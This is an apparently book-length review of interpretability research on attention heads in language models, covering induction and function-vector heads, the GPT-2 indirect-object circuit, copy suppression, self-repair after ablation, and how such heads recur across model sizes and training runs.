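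Researchers removed 3% of heads at a time from Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the task-recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the task-learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing task-recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped far more than expected by chance.

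This could help explain why induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated. In a task with a few fixed labels, a vector that makes all the labels more probable also makes the right one more probable, which raises the head's function-vector score.

However, it can't fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. They took the most probable of the permitted labels as the model's answer, so the model could never answer with anything else. When Llama fell to chance on the letter patterns, it could no longer choose correctly between "Foo" and "Bar", even with its answers limited to those two.

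### Induction over roles instead of tokens

Some heads seem to perform a more abstract kind of induction. In the prompt "sun leg sun, map ice map, cup fog", the word that continues the pattern is "cup", but an ordinary induction head at "fog" has nothing to match because "fog" hasn't appeared before. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B solves such problems. Given two examples, the model answered correctly 95% of the time.

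In one proposed mechanism, heads in the early layers record the role of each word, such as "the one that repeats", symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads fetch the word that has this role. These later heads are called retrieval heads, but they were found by a different test from the retrieval heads that find facts in long texts.

To find symbolic induction heads, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same word has different roles. They moved one head's output from the first prompt to the second and measured how far the answer changed to match the new role. They then ablated heads in order of this effect, starting with the largest, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In the control condition, it reached zero only after they had removed almost every head. This control was easy to beat because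 it used the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, not random heads.

The strength of this effect correlated strongly with the function-vector score (0.82) but hardly at all with the induction score (0.13). Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. If so, the induction and function-vector explanations partly overlap, since a function vector could be the result of induction over roles.

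The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both scores were calculated on the same two kinds of pattern. Two measures of which heads affect the answer to one task should agree. The comparison doesn't show that these heads also supply the function vectors for translation or naming capitals.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested more directly whether symbolic induction heads supply the function vector in Gemma 2-2B. If they do, adding the vector should make the heads unnecessary. The study built a vector for each of two patterns from prompts with ten examples, then added it when the model was given prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on the pattern "A B A" and from 11% to 89% on "A B B". With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.5%.

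With the vector in place, zeroing seven symbolic induction heads had no effect on "A B B", as predicted, but lowered accuracy on "A B A" to 65%. The vector therefore replaces everything these heads contribute to "A B B" but only part of what they contribute to "A B A". Zeroing nine of the later heads that fetch the word lowered accuracy to 13% on "A B A" and 29% on "A B B", so the model needs those heads even when the vector supplies the rule.

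Function-vector heads may not be a single type either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* selected heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the labels in the examples, and found that some of them make the right answer less probable. Yin and Steinhardt's score should keep such heads out of the top 2%, because only heads that make the right answer more probable score highly. A method that selects heads by the size of their response, regardless of its direction, would group both kinds together.

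## Name-mover heads and heads that suppress copying

Some attention heads make the right answer less probable, so ablating them improves the model's score. The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the prediction and raise the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", while negative heads lower it.

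### How the circuit was found

Wang and colleagues started from the prediction and worked backwards. They ran GPT-2 small on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement could affect the prediction only along routes that avoided all other heads. Using this method, called path patching, they found three heads, the name movers, that directly increased the model's preference for "Mary" and two that reduced it. They then used path patching to find the heads that influence where the name movers attend, and repeated the process for earlier heads.

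Their final circuit had 26 heads, each active at a particular position in the sentence. To test it, they mean-ablated everything else in the attention layers, again taking the means from the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell only from 3.56 to 3.10. The table shows how much of the logit difference remained when they also ablated all the heads of one type.

| Head type | Number | What the heads do | Logit difference without them |
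|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | 0.60 |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to "went" | 0.97 |
| Subject-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy her name | 2.11 |
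| Negative | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower her score | 4.07 |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" mainly when the name movers are missing | Not removed as a separate group |

Small differences in the table mean little, because another result in the paper implies that the circuit started at 2.62, not 3.10. The circuit is also incomplete. If it contained every head that matters, removing some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the two differently, and found some that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

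A test without ablation supports the claim that the model detects repeated names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice, made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

### Name-mover heads

At the last position, the three name movers give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The more one of these heads attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

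Name movers copy "John" just as readily if other heads send them to the wrong place. The subject-inhibition heads tell them which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, and found that the logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. $t$ is defined the same way for the information about the name's identity, but is 0 if that information concerns an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". General damage would have moved the difference towards zero, so this is good evidence that the signals from the earlier heads determine which name the name movers copy.

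Even so, ablating all three name movers lowers the full model's logit difference by only about 5%, because later heads change what they do.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (numbering layers and heads from zero), attend to names much as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction. Removing both raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, so they seem to hurt performance on this task.

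McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the token the model is about to copy is the correct answer, so the same behaviour lowers the correct answer's score.

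To see whether such cases are typical, they sampled from the 5% of predictions where mean-ablating L10H7's direct effect raised the loss most. These predictions account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, an earlier token was already among the model's ten most likely predictions, and the head attended strongly to that token and lowered its score more than nearly any other token's.

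The weights of L10H7 support the same conclusion. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, it lowers that token's score more than almost any other token's. For 95.7%, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that token, at least in an idealized setting where nothing else is in the residual stream.

### How much of L10H7 this explains

McDougall and colleagues then designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. Because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, they could edit each token's contribution separately:

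1. They kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with their averages.
2. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.

In the "love" example, the head can still make "love" less likely, but it can't raise the score of "war" or lower the score of an unrelated word.

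They compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The share of the head's behaviour explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{mean-ablated}}}$$

where each $D$ is an average over web text. If ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect shifts the predictions by 0.100 and the special ablation shifts them by 0.023, copy suppression explains 77%. The actual figure was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% on the predictions that depend most on the head.

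This is unusually strong evidence about what a single head does across ordinary text. L10H7 scores highest on this kind of test, but many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50%. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of L10H7's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases aren't allowed to cancel.

The test also uses the head's actual attention weights instead of predicting them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the weights using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, the share explained fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they grouped related words together and fitted two adjustable numbers for every token. Copy suppression is therefore better at describing what the head does than at predicting how strongly the head will do it.

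### Why a model might keep a head that lowers right answers

L10H7 lowers the model's average loss, even though it makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. Most other late heads also have harmful direct effects on more than a quarter of predictions, so a head can be useful overall and still look harmful on one task.

Heads that suppress copying may keep the model from being overconfident. Suppose a model gives a copied token a probability of 98%. Raising that to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats if the token is right. If the token is wrong, the change halves the probability left for all other tokens and raises the loss by 0.69 nats. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than about 98.6% of the time. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 does make GPT-2 small's predictions less confident, but this could be a side effect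 of suppression and not the reason the head developed.

They suggest two other explanations. Early heads may copy words indiscriminately because a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and later heads may learn to correct the resulting errors. Or suppression may compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, which tends to make the model repeat the current token. The second explanation can't fully account for suppression, because a weaker form also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models develop copying first and suppression later, as the first explanation would predict, but the order alone doesn't establish the cause.

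### The same heads when a prompt contradicts a fact

On a different task, the negative heads appear to help the model answer factually. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model copied the false answer about 96% of the time. The four heads that most strongly promoted the copied word include all three name movers from the indirect-object task. The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, suppressed it. Ablating these two together lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

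Ortu and colleagues found that the negative heads favour the true answer, "Apple", only by lowering the score of the false one, "Google", so they don't seem to recall the fact. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers to about 50%.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiment with the original code and data. Zeroing the two heads' attention to the false word lowered factual answers from 412 to 65 out of 10,000, almost exactly the original result. Moderately strengthening random heads in the same layers still left the model mostly copying the false answer, so the choice of heads matters. The close match is evidence that the original calculation was right, but weaker evidence that the finding holds more widely, because the rerun used the same code and prompts.

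A more informative test replaced the false statement with a true one. Multiplying the heads' attention by ten then lowered the share of correct answers in GPT-2 small to below 70%. The same happened with the corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B. This is what one would expect if the heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. If they suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference.

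The gain in factual answers also came largely from prompts in which the subject's name contained the right answer, so the model could copy it. These made up 62% of the prompts used for GPT-2 small. With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the factual answer to 71% of them but to only 23% of the others.

### Suppression in other models

Ablation has also found suppressing heads in models other than GPT-2 small. In fully trained Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over prompts built from the same sentence template, then picked the head in each model whose replacement most reduced the logit difference. The drop was 2.66 in the 160-million-parameter model, 1.76 at 410 million and 1.59 at 1 billion. The drops alone are weak evidence of what the heads do, since some head will always rank first in such a search, but all three heads also attended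 strongly to the second "John" and directly lowered the score for that name. Replacing similar heads in two separately trained GPT-2 models lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51.

These heads help with the task because they suppress "John", whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small suppress "Mary". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also found a head of the helpful kind in GPT-2 Medium. That model's main negative head attends only to the second "John", and path patching ranked it as the most important head for the logit difference. Suppressing heads may therefore raise the score in one model and lower it in another.

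*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) provides some evidence from newer and larger models. It studied pairs of prompts in which adding a negation makes the model abandon its original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the study replaced the outputs of five heads with their outputs on the prompt without the negation. This moved the model's preference back towards the original answer by 21.4% on a normalized scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. The heads evidently help suppress an answer, but the experiment doesn't establish that they suppress copied words in general, as L10H7 does.

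Other evidence comes from weights and direct effects rather than ablation. McDougall and colleagues compared heads in several models on the indirect-object task and on repeated random tokens. Heads that suppressed names in the first test tended to suppress the repeated token in the second. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that attend like induction heads but oppose copying, and some of these are probably heads of the same kind. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used direct effects in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B to confirm that heads favour the factual answer by lowering the score of the copied word.

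However, averaging a head's direct effect across all prompts can hide suppression. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that promotes the copied word when the answer is a place but suppresses it when the answer is a language, so its average effect is close to zero.

### Reuse across tasks

Merullo and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Medium uses the same heads for the name task and a task without names. The prompt for the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. They used path patching to find the most important 2% of heads for each task, and 25 of the 32 heads were shared. Both tasks use the heads that detect repetition and those that copy the answer. The main difference is that the colour task uses three heads that gather information about the object in question, instead of the inhibition heads and negative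 head used in the name task.

The 78% overlap is based on how much each head influences the prediction along particular routes, not on how much performance drops when the head is removed. A more direct test blocked the three information-gathering heads' attention to the object in the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads from the same layers had no effect.

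In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. The gain is less impressive because the experimenters had to specify which colours were wrong. More interestingly, forcing the inhibition heads' attention made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

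Circuit reuse depends on the tasks being similar. When GPT-2 Medium completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the circuit has 18 parts, mostly MLPs and heads that play no role in choosing a name. Only three also belong to the indirect-object circuit. Even a change of wording can alter the connections between heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues tested variants of the indirect-object prompt in 2024 and found that the model reused the circuit but added connections.

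## Why removing an important head may change little

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" over "John" mainly because three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the prediction, yet it does almost as well without them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed all three heads on prompts where the logit difference between the two names was 2.57. The heads directly contributed 2.52 of that difference, but zeroing them reduced it by only 0.28, to 2.29.

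The table shows how the contributions to the logit difference shifted. The row for everything else comes from subtracting the heads from the total.

| Source | Intact | Name movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup heads tripled their contribution. The other 133 heads, including the two negative heads, changed by about as much, from favouring "John" to slightly favouring "Mary".

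### Self-repair as a quantity

Self-repair is the part of a head's direct effect that survives its ablation because something later in the model changes. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. For their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same sum for the name movers, using the logit difference, gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of their direct effect.

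If ablating the head lowered the logit by 0.8 instead, the self-repair would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda treat as damage to later components. Compensation and damage can happen at once, so self-repair is a net figure, and a value of 0.3 might be 0.5 of compensation minus 0.2 of damage.

### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the effect the ablation removed.

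Wang and colleagues, who had found the backup heads in GPT-2 small, guessed that these heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues also described two toy models in which one component writes $x$, a later one writes $f$, and the output is $x + f$. In the first, the later component always writes $-x$, so the output is zero with or without the first component. In the second, the later component writes nothing while $x$ has its normal value, but supplies that value itself if $x$ changes. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both models, although only the second has a real backup.

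Rushing and Nanda moved from layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers. On individual tokens, this repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much ablation would hurt the model's prediction.

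Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a scaling factor $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

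Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the scaling factor by 2%. The logit loses the head's 0.5, but dividing by the smaller factor adds back about 0.3, so it falls by only about 0.2. About 60% of the head's effect appears to have been repaired, even though no later component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure only a rough indication. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the scaling factor on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens for resample ablation.

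They traced another part of the repair to MLP neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and these neurons subtract $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair on a given token, but which neurons did so varied between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

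### Two responses in the name task

McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. They measured how much ablating the name movers changed each later head's contribution to the logit difference, then calculated each head's share of the total change. The negative heads contribute to self-repair because they have less to suppress once the name movers stop promoting "Mary".

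Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. But the rise in the score for "Mary" doesn't seem to be what reduces their attention. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the earlier heads' output that directly raises that score, most backup heads hardly reacted, so they must respond to something else in the output.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can copy names, and that the output of the earliest one could act as a signal that a name has already been copied, which keeps the later ones from copying too. Consistent with this, the backup heads started copying names when they received the vector that the name movers normally read, and they also copy names in some ordinary text with nothing ablated. But if this explanation were right, many other kinds of head should also be repaired, and Rushing and Nanda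 had the impression, which they did not test systematically, that previous-token and induction heads are not.

### Searching for heads that become important

Gong and colleagues start from the idea that a backup should matter more once the heads it backs up are gone. They ablate each remaining head twice, first in the intact model and then in the model without its name movers, and rank heads by how much their effect grows:

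$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{name movers removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{intact})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating head $u$ changes the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Because the measure covers all tokens, it can be computed without specifying that "Mary" is the right answer.

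They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to detect from its effects in the intact model. Suppose the backup writes to the prediction only if the name movers don't. Ablating it in the intact model then changes nothing, just like ablating an irrelevant head, and the two heads can be told apart only after the name movers are removed.

Ranking heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed identifies the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the probability that a ranking puts a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. The best method for estimating each head's effect in the intact model scored 0.665, and measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so comparing the two states identifies backups better than measuring either one alone.

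The result also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads, at a similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, but conditioning on those sets gave an AUC of only about 0.40. Rescaling isn't the cause either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the scaling factors fixed.

The ranking is less precise than its score of 0.941 suggests. Only four of its top eight heads are known backups, and only six of its top 20. The intact model also contains usable clues about which heads are backups. In Gong and colleagues' own tests, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name scored 0.96. These measures find heads that behave like name movers, but they don't show that any of those heads takes over when the name movers are removed.

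To test whether the backups really take over, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they instead held the top eight heads from the growth ranking, and by 0.27 when they held random heads, although that last figure varied widely. Some of the repair must come from other heads, because holding eight heads chosen by one of the rival methods, none of them a known backup, lowered the logit difference by 1.36. Those eight may include the negative heads, which would keep suppressing "Mary" if held at their normal outputs.

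The evidence from other models is weaker, since nobody has a list of known backups for them. Gong and colleagues tested eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads, then removed ten more heads chosen by growth and measured the damage to copying. Removing these ten did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. In three of the models, however, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten chosen by growth. The experiment shows that heads chosen by growth matter for copying, but they may already have mattered before the first four were removed.

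### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components already oppose an important signal in proportion to its strength, and that ablating the source reduces this opposition rather than switching on a backup. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares only the intact model with the ablated one, so they varied the strength of the signal.

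In their main task, Ahmad and colleagues ask a model whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in one fact, which reverses the answer. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set those neurons to values between their normal value and their value on the partner statement, and to values beyond that range.

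They express any such value $v$ as a dose. If the neuron's normal value is $a$ and its value on the partner statement is $a'$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the two answers, and −1 is the full signal for the wrong answer.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. Replacing the neuron's value with 4, the average of the two, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its normal signal for "false". Resampling from a similar text gives a dose near 1 if the statement in that text is also true and near −1 if it is false. The three standard ablations can therefore differ in both strength and direction, and the dose from each can vary from prompt to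 prompt.

For each later component $r$, Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much it contributes to the right verdict at each dose. They fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. The paper calls a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

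One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an $\text{own}_r$ of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. The line with this intercept and slope predicts that the neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the signal is removed and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who removed the signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call this compensation, but the neuron would only have stopped counteracting a signal that was no longer there.

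Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were mainly parts of attention heads. The team had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for components in general.

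A reliable slope does not establish that the response is linear. The fitted straight lines predicted responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, typically to within 9% of a component's range. But a slightly curved line predicted them better, as did interpolating between neighbouring measurements, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The data therefore support a smooth, roughly proportional response within the normal range of the signal and count against a sudden switch in most of these components.

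### The name movers as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap places. They varied the output of the two name movers in layer 9 and examined the ten heads of the known circuit in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the negative head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and a backup head had the next steepest, at −0.127.

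The other three heads were exceptions. The slopes of two backups, L10H1 and L10H6, were too small to distinguish from zero. The second negative head, L11H10, had a curved response, apparently because it responds to the name movers largely through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7, the curve became nearly straight.

The count of seven depends somewhat on the analysis. All ten heads pass under another definition of the reference state, while two of the seven fail if the fit leaves out the intact model.

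This experiment also showed that an ordinary ablation can be uneven. Mean ablation gave both name movers a typical dose of about 0, as intended. But the dose for one, L9H6, fell outside −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for the other. This unevenness could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair, although Ahmad and colleagues didn't test that on ordinary text.

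### Where the two accounts meet

Gong and colleagues' measurements fit a gradual response by the backups better than their description of these heads as dormant. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from then removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. Several heads switching on at different points could produce the same average, but a proportional response is the simpler explanation.

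The two accounts also overlap more than their terms suggest, because a counterweight doesn't have to harm the right answer. For example, a backup with an $\text{own}_r$ of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 without the name movers. One could say that the backup partly takes over from the name movers or that they normally hold it back, since both descriptions fit the same line.

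Gong and colleagues use L10H6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zero the name movers. But Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in the same head. Only Gong and colleagues removed a third name mover, but that can't explain the difference, because that head is in the same layer as L10H6 and so can't affect its input.

The results may differ because the two interventions remove different information. Ahmad and colleagues change which name the name movers favour. At a dose of 0, the heads' output favours neither name but still contains whatever is common to both prompts, which could include a signal that some name has been copied. Zeroing the heads removes this shared content too. If backups respond to such a signal, as Rushing and Nanda suggested, they would react strongly to zeroing and weakly to a change of name.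 Neither study tests this explanation, but it would also explain why the backups' slopes are so small compared with L10H7's.

The studies also disagree about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. However, the two figures measure different things. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, while swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily do so.

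Neither account covers all of self-repair. Ranking heads by how much their effect grows can find replacements, but it would miss a negative head whose effect shrinks when the name movers are removed. The linear law describes only the components that follow it, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that others might be inactive until an ablation activates them.

### Reading a small effect

A head whose ablation changes little may be unimportant, but it's also possible that another component takes over its role when it is removed, or that a component that normally counteracts it does so less. For heads that write directly to the prediction, also measuring the direct effect helps rule out that the head is unimportant, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

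Suppose two heads each have a direct effect of 1.0, and ablating either causes a net drop of 0.3. For the first head, later neurons subtract 0.7 whenever the head is active, so the head and those neurons together contribute only 0.3. For the second, a backup contributes nothing until the head is ablated and then supplies 0.7, so the head contributes the full 1.0 in the intact model. Measuring what the later components contribute before the ablation distinguishes the cases, since it is −0.7 in the first and zero in the second.

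In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone (0.67). Single ablations therefore understate how much the model depends on these heads as a group, as they do for other heads that can be removed one at a time with little effect.

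Self-repair is less likely to distort findings about which heads matter most. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually have much larger effects than the rest, so even a heavily repaired head can still stand out. The distortion is a greater risk for borderline heads and for comparisons between heads with different amounts of repair. To limit it, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factors fixed, though neither step would stop a backup from responding.

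## What stays the same across model sizes, seeds and architectures

The claim that language models have name-mover heads could mean that every model develops at least one, that all models have about the same number, that the heads are in the same layers, or that every model depends on them equally. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, two models might both have heads that attend to "Mary", while only one needs those heads to predict her name.

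The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained models learn the same mechanisms. In its strong form, similar models trained in similar ways end up with the same circuits, while in its weak form they share general principles that each model implements in its own, partly arbitrary way. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between the two as unresolved in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. For attention heads, the evidence favours the weak form. The same types of head keep appearing, but their number, position and importance vary, sometimes even between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights.

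### The same types form at predictable times

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched copies saved during training for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks.

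Most of the models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned to complete the Mary-and-John sentences. Heads that suppress copying appeared in the same period.

The heads also worked together in much the same way. For each step of the Mary-and-John circuit, Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from ablating heads of the expected type as a share of the damage from ablating every head that could have played the same part. The share was above 70% for the name movers and copy suppressors, which write the answer, in every model from 160 million parameters up. It was generally above 50% for the earlier steps. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate-token heads, though other models did.

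A share of just over 50% means other heads could still contribute a lot in some other way. The Pythia models also have the same training data and design, so their agreement is weak evidence about other model families.

The agreement on timing may come from the training recipe. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (how many texts a model reads before each update to its weights) and the context size $C$ (how many tokens each text contains). They found that induction heads start to form after about this many tokens:

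$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates, before induction heads develop. With 512 such texts, it gives about 410 million tokens but only 780 updates. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the number of parameters made no significant difference. Since the Pythia models all read 2.1 million tokens per update, they should develop induction heads at about the same time whatever their size.

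Induction heads don't depend on particular training texts either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) identified the texts that most helped induction heads and previous-token heads form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For induction heads, many of these texts were repetitive code and markup. Removing the most helpful texts, up to 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating those texts made them form sooner, but the heads eventually reached similar scores either way.

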